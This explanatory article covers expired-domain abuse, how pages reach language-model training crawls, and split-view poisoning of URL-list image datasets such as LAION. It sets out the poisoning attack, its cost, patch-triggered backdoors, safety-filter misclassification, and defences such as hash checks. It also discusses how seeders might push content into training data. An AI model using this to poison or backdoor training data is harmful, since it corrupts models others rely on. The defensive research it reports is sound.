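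Even a brief success can pay for a domain. A false story about bus passes received an estimated 1.85 million views in Discover. If 2% of those views led to a click, the page would have had 37,000 visits. With three adverts, each earning $3 per 1,000 appearances, the site would have made about $333, roughly 18 times the median price on Dynadot's marketplace. The click and advertising rates are assumptions, but with returns like these, a spammer might not mind losing the domain soon afterwards.

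Google told Waugh that its systems keep Search "99% spam-free". That figure covers Search as a whole, and Google could reach it even if a large share of repurposed domains ranked well, because they are a tiny part of the web. The Discover stories, on the other hand, cover only the sites that succeeded, and nobody outside Google knows how many similar sites failed.

### Why buyers kept paying

Sable Squirrel, the football streaming operation, registered more domains in 2024 than in any other year and bought heavily in May 2026, more than two years after Google's announcement. An operation that pays thousands of dollars for a domain presumably still benefits from it.

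Buyers of expired domains may want something other than a high position on Google. The 2024 registrations include cheap lookalike names as well as expired domains, so they are weak evidence of the value of old links. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* (2026) reports Infoblox's view that the operation buys expired domains for their inherited traffic as well as their authority. Visitors can arrive through old links on other websites without using a search engine, and some security products may trust old domains regardless of how Google ranks them.

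Sable Squirrel quickly puts the expired domains it buys to use. It would have reason to do so if Google demoted repurposed sites after a few weeks, or if the old sites' remaining visitors gradually stopped coming.

Link sellers can also make money from an old domain that doesn't rank in Google. Many of the guest-post sites in BuzzStream's database had no search traffic, but their owners offered posts for sale. A site that loses its place in Google's results can keep its Domain Rating, which helps set its prices.

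Other search engines may also keep sending visitors. Bing does not appear to have a separate rule on expired domains, though its general rules against manipulation could cover some of the same sites.

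## What counts as credibility in a training crawl

Google ranks pages for people who will read them, so it has reason to care who vouches for a site. Curators of training data want text that improves a model, and few of the steps they use depend on a site's reputation.

A page passes through seven stages between the open web and a training corpus. A crawler finds the page, schedules the fetch and sets how many other pages to take from the same site. Curators then apply blocklists, score the text with quality classifiers, remove duplicates and set the proportions of the final mixture. The table shows what determines the outcome of each stage in the publicly documented pipelines, most of which start from Common Crawl.

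| Stage | What decides the outcome | Do links to the site count? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a page or sitemap that the crawler knows leads to the address | Yes |
| Crawl priority | The site's centrality, adjusted for the time since the last fetch | Yes |
| Depth per site | The site's centrality, up to a limit | Yes |
| Blocklists | The site's name and the words in its addresses | No |
| Quality classifiers | The text of the page | No |
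| Deduplication | Whether similar text appears elsewhere | No |
| Mixing | Usually the source, topic or format | Only in experiments |

None of the seven stages uses a domain's registration date or the standing of the account behind a post. The closest thing to an exception is a list of pages based on Reddit votes, which some curators have used instead of an ordinary crawl.

### How a site gets into the crawl

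A crawler can fetch only the addresses on its list. Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation's report on the nonprofit, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl relied mainly on lists donated by other organisations, including the search engine startup blekko. It now finds new addresses in pages it has already crawled, in smaller crawls run for this purpose, and in sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish. It uses harmonic centrality to limit which of these addresses it adds.

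A crawl can therefore leave out a site if the crawler finds no links to it. In a May 2026 post to Common Crawl's mailing list, *Inclusion check for an AI-native company domain (neogenesis.app)*, 허예솔 asked why an automation company's website was missing from three recent crawls. The site allowed Common Crawl's crawler, and pages on Hugging Face, GitHub and Wikidata linked to it. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl replied that the reason was a "lack of incoming links". He said the three crawls had found none, and that the crawler doesn't go deep enough into GitHub or Hugging Face to have seen the ones there. He did not offer to add the site by hand.

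Timing alone could explain this case. Common Crawl names each crawl after a week of the year, and these three are numbered 8, 12 and 17. The site went live on 27 April 2026, so the first two crawls took place before it existed, and the third probably did too. Lindahl's answer is still a first-hand statement of what the crawler needs, and it shows that a link helps only if the crawler fetches the page it is on.

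Some of the most respected sites block Common Crawl's crawler. Baack names The New York Times and Facebook among those that block it from most or all of their pages. *The Hidden Authority Signal* (Yesilyurt, 2026) cites an Atlantic investigation that found the 1,000 leading websites now block it more often than any other crawler. An SEO customer who pays for a link or guest post on one of these sites may gain nothing in Common Crawl.

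### Which pages the crawler fetches, and how many

Each monthly crawl takes two to three billion pages, a small part of what the database holds. According to Baack, Common Crawl scores each address by starting with the harmonic centrality of its domain, then adding or subtracting points depending on when it last fetched the page. Pages it has never fetched, or has not fetched for some time, score higher. It then adjusts the qualifying score until the crawl reaches its planned size. About half of the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one.

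Centrality also affects how many pages Common Crawl takes from each domain. Wikipedia always qualifies, but no crawl has ever contained all of it.

Common Crawl ranks domains and hosts but not individual pages. Nagel (2020), in *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, explained that the pages of one monthly crawl link to about 50 billion different URLs, too many to rank easily. The crawler instead derives a page's priority from the rank of its site, so a new guest post starts with some of the standing that its host site built over many years. Borrowed reputation works in crawling much as it does in Google's search rankings.

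An old domain gets no bonus for its age, although it has had longer to collect links. If those links remain after the domain is sold, it probably keeps its rank. Yesilyurt, an SEO consultant, scanned expired domains and found a few with decent positions in Common Crawl's rankings. He concedes that the reliability of these results is debatable.

Once Common Crawl starts crawling a domain, it usually continues to. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) compared 51 of its crawls from 2020 to 2025. They modelled the domains eligible for crawling as a stable core that appears in every crawl, about 40% of the total, and a remainder that comes and goes. They estimate that at least three quarters of eligible domains appear in any one crawl, so becoming eligible is harder for a domain than being picked afterwards.

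Paris and colleagues describe the core as the well-linked part of the web but leave the breakdown by centrality rank to later work. Their 40% figure measures how stable the crawl is, but not how much of that stability comes from links. They also point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

### What the filters look at

Curators often discard more than 90% of crawled data before training a model, according to Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) in *CRAW4LLM*.

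Blocklists are the only common filter that gives a site's name any weight, and they can only count against it. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, used a blocklist of 4.6 million addresses to build its RefinedWeb dataset. The University of Toulouse maintains the list, mainly so that schools can control what pupils see. The institute also scored addresses by keyword, and it used both methods only to remove adult content. A respected old domain passes this filter, as does one registered this morning. A listed domain stays blocked after it is sold, even if councils and hospitals link to it.

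To build a quality classifier, curators collect examples of text they want and of ordinary web text, and train a small model to tell the two apart. The model scores every page by how closely it resembles the good examples. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) reviewed the classifiers behind the main open datasets and found that all of them score pages on their text alone, so the same article gets the same score on a national newspaper's website and on a week-old domain.

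Writing style passes for credibility here. A classifier trained on encyclopedias and textbooks will favour clear, informative prose whether or not it is true. Baack quotes a warning that heavy filtering selects pages "superficially resembling the high quality data". A seeder can therefore pass the filter by writing well, even with no reputation, and paid links won't make up for bad writing.

Deduplication compares pages and deletes copies and near-copies. The standard methods compare only text, so being better linked doesn't make a site's copy more likely to be kept. A seeder who publishes the same article on forty sites may end up with a single copy in the corpus.

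In the last stage, curators decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. Many add small, trusted collections, such as a copy of Wikipedia, to a larger set of web pages. They are judging the reputation of a named source, so a new site doesn't join Wikipedia's share of the data by getting a link from it. Other curators sort pages by topic and format, then train small models on different mixtures to see which proportions work best.

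### The claim that links buy presence in models

Burns stated on 19 January 2026 that both harmonic centrality and PageRank guide Common Crawl's crawler. PageRank's role is unclear, because Baack's interview with the main crawl engineer and Ostendorff's paper, also from Common Crawl, mention only harmonic centrality.

According to Burns, marketers infer from this that sites with high centrality are crawled more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and make up more of the text that models learn from. Yesilyurt had asked twelve days earlier whether this gives models a "baseline familiarity" with certain sources. The marketing agency Fractl treats much of this causal chain as settled and presents it as a reason to value links from central sites. On the AI SEO & Business Automation Podcast, James Dooley interviewed Burns about raising a site's centrality to strengthen a brand's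 presence in language models. By June, Burns was telling marketers that "if you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model" (*Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, 2026).

That slogan overstates the case. Some models train on text from outside Common Crawl, and a site's text can enter a corpus through a copy or quotation elsewhere. But the beginning of the marketers' chain matches what Common Crawl's engineers have said for years. The step from archives to training text is the doubtful part.

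Crawling the same page more often doesn't reliably produce more training text. If a crawler fetches an unchanged page in twelve monthly crawls, a curator who removes duplicates across all twelve will keep one copy, while a curator who cleans each crawl separately might keep all twelve. Fetching more pages from a site adds text more reliably, provided that their text passes the filters. If a classifier keeps half of a site's pages, fetching 100 pages instead of 10 would raise the number kept from 5 to 50.

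Domains can also rank near the top of Common Crawl's centrality ranking while supplying little or no text. In Yesilyurt's list for the last three months of 2025, googleapis.com came second, googletagmanager.com fifth and gstatic.com eighth. These domains rank highly because millions of websites load code and other files from them, but they contain hardly any prose. Facebook came first, although it blocks the crawler from most or all of its pages.

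Marketers point out that other highly ranked domains, such as YouTube and Wikipedia, are among those chatbots cite most. Burns and Yesilyurt both acknowledge that this may have several causes. Burns reports preliminary results from Brie Moreau, a marketer who analysed more than two million citations. Chatbots cited the page in first place on Google about 46 to 48% of the time, and the page in tenth place about 19 to 20% of the time. This suggests that chatbots find many of these pages by searching as they answer, so a high citation count is weak evidence about training data.

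Yesilyurt writes that nobody yet knows whether Common Crawl's rankings independently predict how visible a site will be to language models, but he ends the page by calling them "one of the cleaner predictors of AI citations".

### Whether well-linked sites supply better text

Ostendorff tested whether centrality leads a crawler to the kind of text curators keep. He randomly chose 224 archive files, about 0.25% of the total, from Common Crawl's February and March 2024 crawl. After dropping hosts with fewer than three pages, he had 3.01 million pages from 532,628 hosts. He scored every page with ten classifiers, six designed to measure quality and four to identify topics such as science or medicine.

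He first measured how much a page's score depends on where it comes from:

$$\text{Between-host share} = \frac{\text{variance between hosts}}{\text{variance between hosts} + \text{variance within hosts}}$$

Depending on the classifier, between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores lies between hosts. The share would be 100% if all the pages on each host scored the same, and 0% if knowing the host didn't help predict a page's score. The classifiers score a page's text without information about its host, but good sites mostly publish text that scores well.

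Ostendorff then simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the pages. One took hosts in random order and another took the most central hosts first. A third, the oracle, started with the hosts that had the largest share of good pages, information no real crawler could have in advance. The centrality crawl collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as the random crawl, and the oracle collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many.

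Ranking hosts by centrality did worse than random order under the classifier from DCLM, a widely used project for testing training data, partly because the hosts were in different languages. The DCLM classifier learned from English text, yet it gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts only 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language, so mixing languages makes well-linked hosts look worse than they are. Across all hosts, the correlation between centrality and the DCLM score was -0.083, on a scale from -1 to 1. Among English hosts alone, it was +0.064 with DCLM and +0.237 with another classifier, FineWeb-Edu, so links carry some information about the quality of English text, but not much.

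The last test used Common Crawl's actual crawl. For 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff compared coverage (the share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched) with the share of those fetched pages that a strict quality filter had kept. The correlation was -0.08, and it was also slightly negative in each of the six crawls from 2021 to 2024 that he examined.

The crawler had fetched nearly all the known pages of most hosts. The hosts it had barely crawled had better text, with a median of 20% of pages passing the filter, against 4% on those it had crawled almost fully. Assuming that each host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, Ostendorff estimates that the crawl missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. Many of these belong to news publishers and scholarly repositories, probably because these sites have far more pages than the crawler was allowed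 to fetch.

This limit may hurt guest posts on a large news site. The crawler takes more pages because of the site's standing, but it picks them from a huge archive and may miss the post. A page on a small site that is already in the crawl may have a better chance of being included.

### Why a link can still decide whether a site is crawled

Ostendorff's figure of -0.08 is a correlation between coverage and quality, so it doesn't show that links have no effect on the crawler. If Common Crawl decided coverage entirely by links, and links had nothing to do with quality, the correlation would still be close to zero.

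The sample also contains only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it excludes any site that the crawler never found for lack of links. The simulations only reorder visits to hosts that the crawler had already found. Ostendorff also distinguishes quality from discovery, and notes that a host with poor text of its own may still link to useful pages elsewhere.

For a small site, a link probably matters most for getting into the crawl in the first place. One link from the web's core can bring a new domain close to many others, as the arithmetic of bought links showed. If Common Crawl then fetches nearly all of the site's few pages, more links would add little, whereas for a site with thousands of pages they could still increase the number crawled.

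No published experiment seems to have measured how much links affect whether a site is crawled. A good one would randomly choose which new sites receive links, then compare how many sites with and without them appear in the next few crawls. For now, the evidence that links matter comes from Common Crawl's own descriptions of its crawler.

Ostendorff also tried a method that needs no links once a host is known. The crawler fetches three pages from each host, scores them, and uses the rest of its budget on the hosts whose samples scored best. This collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. Crawling central hosts more deeply hardly improved on the shallow crawl.

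Under that policy, a new owner could borrow a site's reputation in a different way, by keeping its good old articles to get a deeper crawl for the rest of its content. Operators who adopt the policy would have reason to resample sites regularly, including both new and old pages.

### Links as routes to good pages

Yu and colleagues also tested crawling by links, but judged the results by training models on the pages. They used a snapshot of 900 million English pages with the links between them, and simulated crawlers that each collected 20 million pages. One crawler prioritized the pages with the most inbound links, a count that closely follows PageRank, while another chose pages at random. They then trained a small model on each collection and tested it on 23 tasks.

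| How the crawler chose pages | Model's score, as a share of the oracle's |
|---|---|
| Most inbound links first | 69.5% |
| At random | 78.1% |
| Best text first (Craw4LLM) | 95.3% |

The oracle is a model trained on a sample of the best-scoring tenth of the whole snapshot. Choosing pages by popularity worked worse than choosing them at random. Even when Yu and colleagues let both crawlers collect twice as many pages and keep the best half, random choice scored higher, 87.7% against 83.3%.

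Their own method, Craw4LLM, uses links differently. It scores the text of every page it finds, keeps the best pages and follows their links to find more. This works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. A link from a good page helps the crawler find the linked page sooner, but the crawler still scores that page on its own text.

Yu and colleagues report that Craw4LLM needed only 21% as many pages as the link-counting crawler to train an equally good model. That figure leaves out pages Craw4LLM fetched and scored but put aside. With those included, it needed 48% as many.

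The experiment uses a fixed snapshot in which the simulated crawlers already had every page available. Like Ostendorff's simulations, it tests whether links identify useful text and can't show how often a real crawler misses a site that nobody links to.

### Mixing central sites with obscure ones

Position in the web's network of links can also help after a crawl, as Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, found with a method they call WebGraphMix. They started with pages that had already been through filters and deduplication, and scored each host by its betweenness centrality:

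$$B(v) = \sum_{a,\,b}\frac{T(a,b)}{R(a,b)}$$

The sum runs over every pair of other hosts, *a* and *b*. *R(a,b)* is the number of shortest routes from *a* to *b*, and *T(a,b)* is the number of those that pass through *v*. A host scores high if it connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart. For example, if four hosts can reach five others only through *v*, those 20 pairs add 20 to its score.

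Badoni and colleagues drew half of their training text from the highest-scoring hosts and half from the lowest. A 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% on 23 tasks when trained on this mixture and 39.8% when trained on pages chosen uniformly at random. Selecting pages with a measure closely related to PageRank gave 39.6%, slightly worse than random selection.

The 41.4% came from the best of several mixtures tried, so luck may account for some of the gain. With a smaller model, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points. The results with a quality classifier are more convincing. The classifier alone gave 42.3%, all 18 combinations of centrality and classifier scores did better, and the best reached 43.8%.

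These results are consistent with Ostendorff's because the two studies used centrality for different purposes. Ostendorff used it to find good pages, which worked poorly, while Badoni and colleagues used it to make the training text more varied. They suggest that central sites supply widely shared patterns of language and reasoning, obscure sites supply specialised knowledge, and the model benefits from having both. The studies also measured centrality differently, and one counted pages that passed a classifier while the other tested finished models. Both found that preferring pages with a high PageRank does little good. The DCLM project also sorted pages into five groups by PageRank and found that training on any one group produced no better a model than training on a random sample.

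Climbing the centrality rankings would not help a seeder get a site into WebGraphMix. Half of the mixture's text comes from the least central hosts, where new and unknown sites rank, and it also includes text from the most central hosts. A site that bought enough links to leave the bottom group but not enough to reach the top one could be excluded, depending on where the curator set the limits.

### Pages that Reddit users voted for

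Reddit votes are the clearest case of public approval being used to choose what a model learns from. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on WebText, a dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma. Other researchers made a public imitation, OpenWebText. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, produced a larger version, OpenWebText2, from pages posted up to April 2020 with at least three upvotes.

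For these datasets, the curators counted the votes on each post and did not consider the age of the poster's account or the karma it had collected elsewhere. An aged account could still have helped by getting a link into a community that turns new accounts away. But the threshold was only three votes, which a few friends or fake accounts could have supplied.

Reddit votes also influence the selection of pages that nobody posted there. When EleutherAI filtered Common Crawl for its training collection, The Pile, its example of good text was OpenWebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had liked. Its classifier kept pages that resembled those, so a page could pass without any votes, links or history of its own.

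Baack objects to this use of Reddit because its users are mostly white and male. The site also struggled for years to moderate toxic communities, whose links probably went into the datasets too, he argues. Three upvotes show that a few people in one community approved of a post, but they may not have checked the page it links to.

These datasets come from existing posts, so an account bought today can't add anything to them. A seeder could benefit only if a developer collected a new list in the same way.

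### What the large developers don't disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Common Crawl and open datasets. Baack notes that the makers of some popular models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, had disclosed nothing about their training data. OpenAI also has its own crawler. Outsiders don't know how the big developers' private crawlers find new sites, how many pages they take from each, or whether links influence those choices.

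Their filters are just as obscure. Open pipelines don't use links to assess quality, although tools for using them exist. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which features of the link network improved web spam detection, and a 2025 project that trains a model on Common Crawl's link map to predict how credible a source is. Common Crawl also publishes its rankings for anyone to use.

Google has an even better starting point, since it already judges sites for Search. Excluding the domains it has penalised from its own models' training data would extend its rule on expired domain abuse beyond search results. But if it favoured sites that rank well, a buyer whose domain had escaped notice would benefit in both search results and training data. There seems to be no public evidence that Google does either.

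Yesilyurt reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. The donations suggest that the companies value the archive, but not that they use its rankings to choose training data.

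## Buying expired domains that a published dataset already lists

A buyer who wants a page in Common Crawl's next archive depends on links, the crawler's schedule and the curator's filters. Some datasets give a buyer more certainty, because their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and each user downloads the content later. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it, even if no other site links to the domain and Google doesn't rank it.

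### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Most of these datasets pair images with captions. LAION-5B, from the nonprofit LAION, lists more than five billion pairs. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and other people own the copyright, so LAION publishes only the addresses and captions. A follow-up called CommonPool works the same way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how its maintainers took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl archives of 2014 to 2022, downloaded and filtered the images, and released a table of 12.8 billion addresses without the images. Each user then runs a program that downloads the images again.

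Years can pass between the maintainers' download and the user's. If a domain expires in between, its buyer can put a different image at the same address, and the user's program will pair that image with the old caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and the user see different content. Poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. The buyer can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list.

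This is a kind of residual trust, but users place it in the list rather than in the domain. They accept whatever the address returns because the list's maintainers once checked what was there.

### What $60 would have bought

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets published between 2010 and 2022. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
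|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | At least 15 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | At least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | At least 33 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | At least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | At least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | At least 7 |

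"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 a year, roughly the price of four ordinary .com registrations, would have given someone control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Larger shares cost more per image. By the table's figures, $1,000 would have bought control of about five times as much of LAION-400M as $60, for 17 times the money.

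The paper also says $60 would have been enough for 0.01% of every dataset it examined. But for LAION-2B-en, its table gives only "at least 0.01%" for $1,000, so the $60 estimate is most reliable for the two datasets in the headline.

The researchers looked up every listed domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They left out names that resellers held, and took prices from the registrar Google Domains in July 2023. Older datasets tended to have more expired domains, but COYO-700M already had some on the day it came out, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses. On that day, $1,000 would have bought enough of them to control 0.1% of the dataset.

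### Whether anyone was still downloading

A buyer can affect only people who download the images after the purchase. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year, starting in August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on the six domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. They still found more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have altered. This count excludes anyone who spread a download over several machines or downloaded only part of a dataset.

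They altered none of these downloads. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so users were no worse off than if the domains had stayed unregistered. Each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to an owner who had lost it by accident. In his talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini told recent users of these datasets that "you have trusted me not to poison you".

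The researchers also checked whether somebody had already done this. In CC3M, they looked at domains with more than ten images for pictures that had changed along with the domain's owner. They found one such domain, and its new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains. These results are reassuring about the period before the paper drew attention to the method, but they don't cover the years since.

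### What the altered images could do

The 0.01% benchmark comes from earlier work on models that learn to match images with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis altered 300 of the 3 million examples in a dataset and made the model mislabel any image carrying a small patch. They needed as few as three examples to make it mislabel one particular image. However, they could also write the captions, which a domain buyer can't do.

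Carlini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the original captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced only images whose addresses were on domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total, then trained a model on that copy. With 1,000 altered images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases. In 90% of cases, a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion would have classed a harmless picture as unsafe. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten targets and one trained model, but the experiment shows that controlling the images alone can be enough to cause such errors.

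### Rejecting images that have changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and for a well-designed hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches. The maintainers compute the hash *h* of each image when they build the list, and publish it beside the address. The user's program computes the hash of whatever it downloads, *H(x′)*, and keeps the image only if

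$$H(x') = h$$

The buyer of a domain can then make an image disappear but can't replace it.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, also lists published hashes as a protection against poisoning.

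LAION (2024) says it computed its hashes in early 2023 in response to the study. When researchers later found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION compared its hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION describes these hashes as MD5, an older type, whereas Carlini and colleagues say SHA-256. People can construct two files that share an MD5 hash, but a domain buyer would have to match the hash of an image already on the list, which is much harder.

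Published hashes protect users only if their download program checks each image against them. LAION's claim that the hashes ensure no unknown image can enter a training set assembled from its new list depends on that check. The check also can't detect an image that was replaced before the maintainers computed its hash. If someone had replaced a LAION-400M image in 2022 and LAION had then hashed the new image, that image would pass the check.

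### What the check costs

Honest websites often resize, recompress or watermark their images, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original CC3M images from 2018, so they could measure how many images a hash check would reject. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard 62% of the images that could still be downloaded, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

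Perceptual hashes are less strict, because similar-looking images get similar codes. COYO-700M includes them. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match a perceptual hash, so these hashes offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. The researchers replied that the protection was missing almost everywhere, and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes since they first released the paper. They also reported that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the integrity check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Both sides have a point, since the defence was well known but using it on CC3M means giving up two thirds of the dataset.

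Maintainers can avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that does this, partly because other people can change what an open-web link leads to. The dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes a similar case for CommonCatalog, which uses images under Creative Commons licences. Both datasets are limited in size because they can include only images that the maintainers may legally copy. Public Domain 12M is about a thousandth the size of CommonPool.

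Another option is to identify each version of a dataset by its hash instead of a web address, as file-sharing networks do. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents a small dataset of dog-dropping photographs, explains that any change to the data produces a new hash. Nobody can take over a hash by buying a domain, although somebody still has to store the files.

### How the estimate has aged

The $60 figure is for 2023. The price today could be higher or lower, because more of the listed domains have had time to expire but other buyers may have taken the cheapest ones. In a later version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues added three datasets from 2023. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of two of them and 0.02% of the third. Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, put the cost of 0.01% as low as $10, but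 their conference slides give no measurement to support it.

Other recent figures concern dead links, which are much more common than expired domains. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports that its researchers could download fewer than 90% of the DataComp images they wanted. The domains behind most dead links can't be bought, because the site's owner has merely deleted the image or restricted access to it. In CC3M, only about 1% of the images were on expired domains in 2022, but about 12% had gone offline by 2023.

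The lists are still in use. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024, though these downloads contain only the address tables and some users may never have fetched the images. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, released new captions for about 490 million images, two thirds of them from DataComp. Projects like this replace the old captions with descriptions of what is in the picture. If a domain buyer had swapped the picture first, the new caption would describe the replacement, and a mismatch between image and caption would no longer reveal the swap.

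Dataset users now handle dead links well, but that doesn't protect them from substituted images. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected 100,000 images from another dataset of addresses. The program replaced each failed download with one from a new address and rejected partial files and error pages. A complete image from a domain's new owner would have passed those checks.

### Why stored text is different

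A curator who builds a text corpus from Common Crawl's March 2024 archive gets the pages as they were in March 2024, and someone who buys one of those domains today can't change them. LAION published a list of URLs years ago, and users download the content from those URLs themselves, so someone who buys a listed domain today can change what later users download.

The buyer can still get new text into the next crawl, because if Common Crawl returns to the domain, it saves whatever the new owner has put there. That copy is as permanent as the earlier copy of the original owner's site. A curator can avoid the new text by using only archives from before the sale, but may collect both versions by combining old and new archives.

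A hash can check that a LAION image hasn't changed, but it can't protect a new crawl, which is meant to collect pages that have changed. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare against, and that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest page might change between visits. They suggest accepting content only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more of them, but they leave the details to others.

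Storing the text doesn't make it trustworthy either. The same paper estimates that vandals could have put false edits into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia articles in a published snapshot, without accounting for bans and limits on editing. Editors would soon have reversed the changes on the live site, but the snapshot would have kept them. The researchers made no edits to test this. They recommend that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

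The sources of a language model's dataset can also change hands cheaply while the software that collects from them carries on as before. The price of controlling 0.01% of the dataset doesn't apply to language models, because the buyer of a LAION domain acquires thousands of entries already in the dataset. In a monthly crawl of two to three billion pages, 0.01% is 200,000 to 300,000 pages, which the buyer would have to write, get crawled and get past the filters and deduplication. The 60% and 90% success rates don't apply either, because they come from a model that matches images with captions.

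Language models that also learn from pictures are an exception. Two of the three datasets added in the later version, MMC4 and OBELISC, consist of web documents with images among the text. They include the text but only the addresses of the images, so the buyer of an expired domain could replace a picture but not the words around it.

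## How to detect that a domain or account has changed hands

A charity's old domain can keep its rank in a crawl after a casino buys it, as long as the old links remain. If whoever computes the rank reset it at the sale, the casino would have no reason to pay more than the price of a new domain. In Tadelis's market for names, customers cannot see that the owner has changed. A defender who can see the change reduces what the name is worth to the buyer. If defenders detected 60% of sales immediately and reset the rank, a history worth $1,000 to an undetected buyer would be worth about $400 at the time of purchase.

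Google's patent application *Information retrieval based on historical data* (Google Patents, 2005) proposes a reset of this kind. A search engine would estimate the date on which a domain changed its focus, then ignore or discount links from before that date. The application shows that Google considered the idea, but not that its search engine uses it.

### What a sale leaves behind

The clearest sign that a domain has changed hands is a new creation date on a name that existed before. Infoblox finds such names by comparing each newly observed domain with its own record of every domain it has seen. It needs that record because the registry's date shows only when the current registration began. A new date doesn't prove that there is a new owner, because someone who missed a renewal and then registered their own name again would also get one.

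This method can miss many sales, because a domain that changes hands before deletion, whether at a registrar's auction or in a private sale, normally keeps its original creation date. Sable Squirrel bought most of its expired domains on GoDaddy, which auctions names before deletion, so creation dates may reveal few of its purchases. ICANN requires registries for generic endings to publish creation dates, but many country registries publish none.

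A new registrar or new name servers (the computers that direct visitors to a domain's website) may also point to a sale. Infoblox used these changes to try to work out what had happened to the domains in its count, but found that they often had several possible explanations. Owners move between registrars, investors set up names to look like ordinary websites, and privacy services hide the registrant's identity. Dated copies of registration records can help. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026), a study of abandoned apps for internet-connected devices, uses them to look for new owners behind the addresses that the apps still contact.

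A gap of several months in a site's archived pages may mean that the domain's registration lapsed, but it is weak evidence. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built monthly maps of the web from Common Crawl, and between 15% and 24% of the domains in one map were missing from the next. Only a small fraction of those domains can have changed hands within the month.

Text can reveal a sale that doesn't appear in the registration record. Google's application suggests comparing a page with its anchor text, the clickable words in links to it. If a council's link reads "support for carers" and the page offers slot machines, the site has probably changed. This comparison fails when the buyer imitates the old site. The agency that bought the Crystal Cathedral domain began with what looked like a copy of the church's pages, and the revived Ashland Daily Tidings kept publishing local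 news.

| Evidence | Sales it can miss | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| New creation date | Names sold before deletion, and many country endings | The old owner registered the name again |
| New registrar or name servers | Buyers who keep the same companies | The owner changed hosting company |
| Gap in archived pages | Names that return to use quickly | The crawler did not visit |
| Break in topic or language | Buyers who imitate the old site | The owner rebranded or translated the site |

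### Excluding every domain that changes

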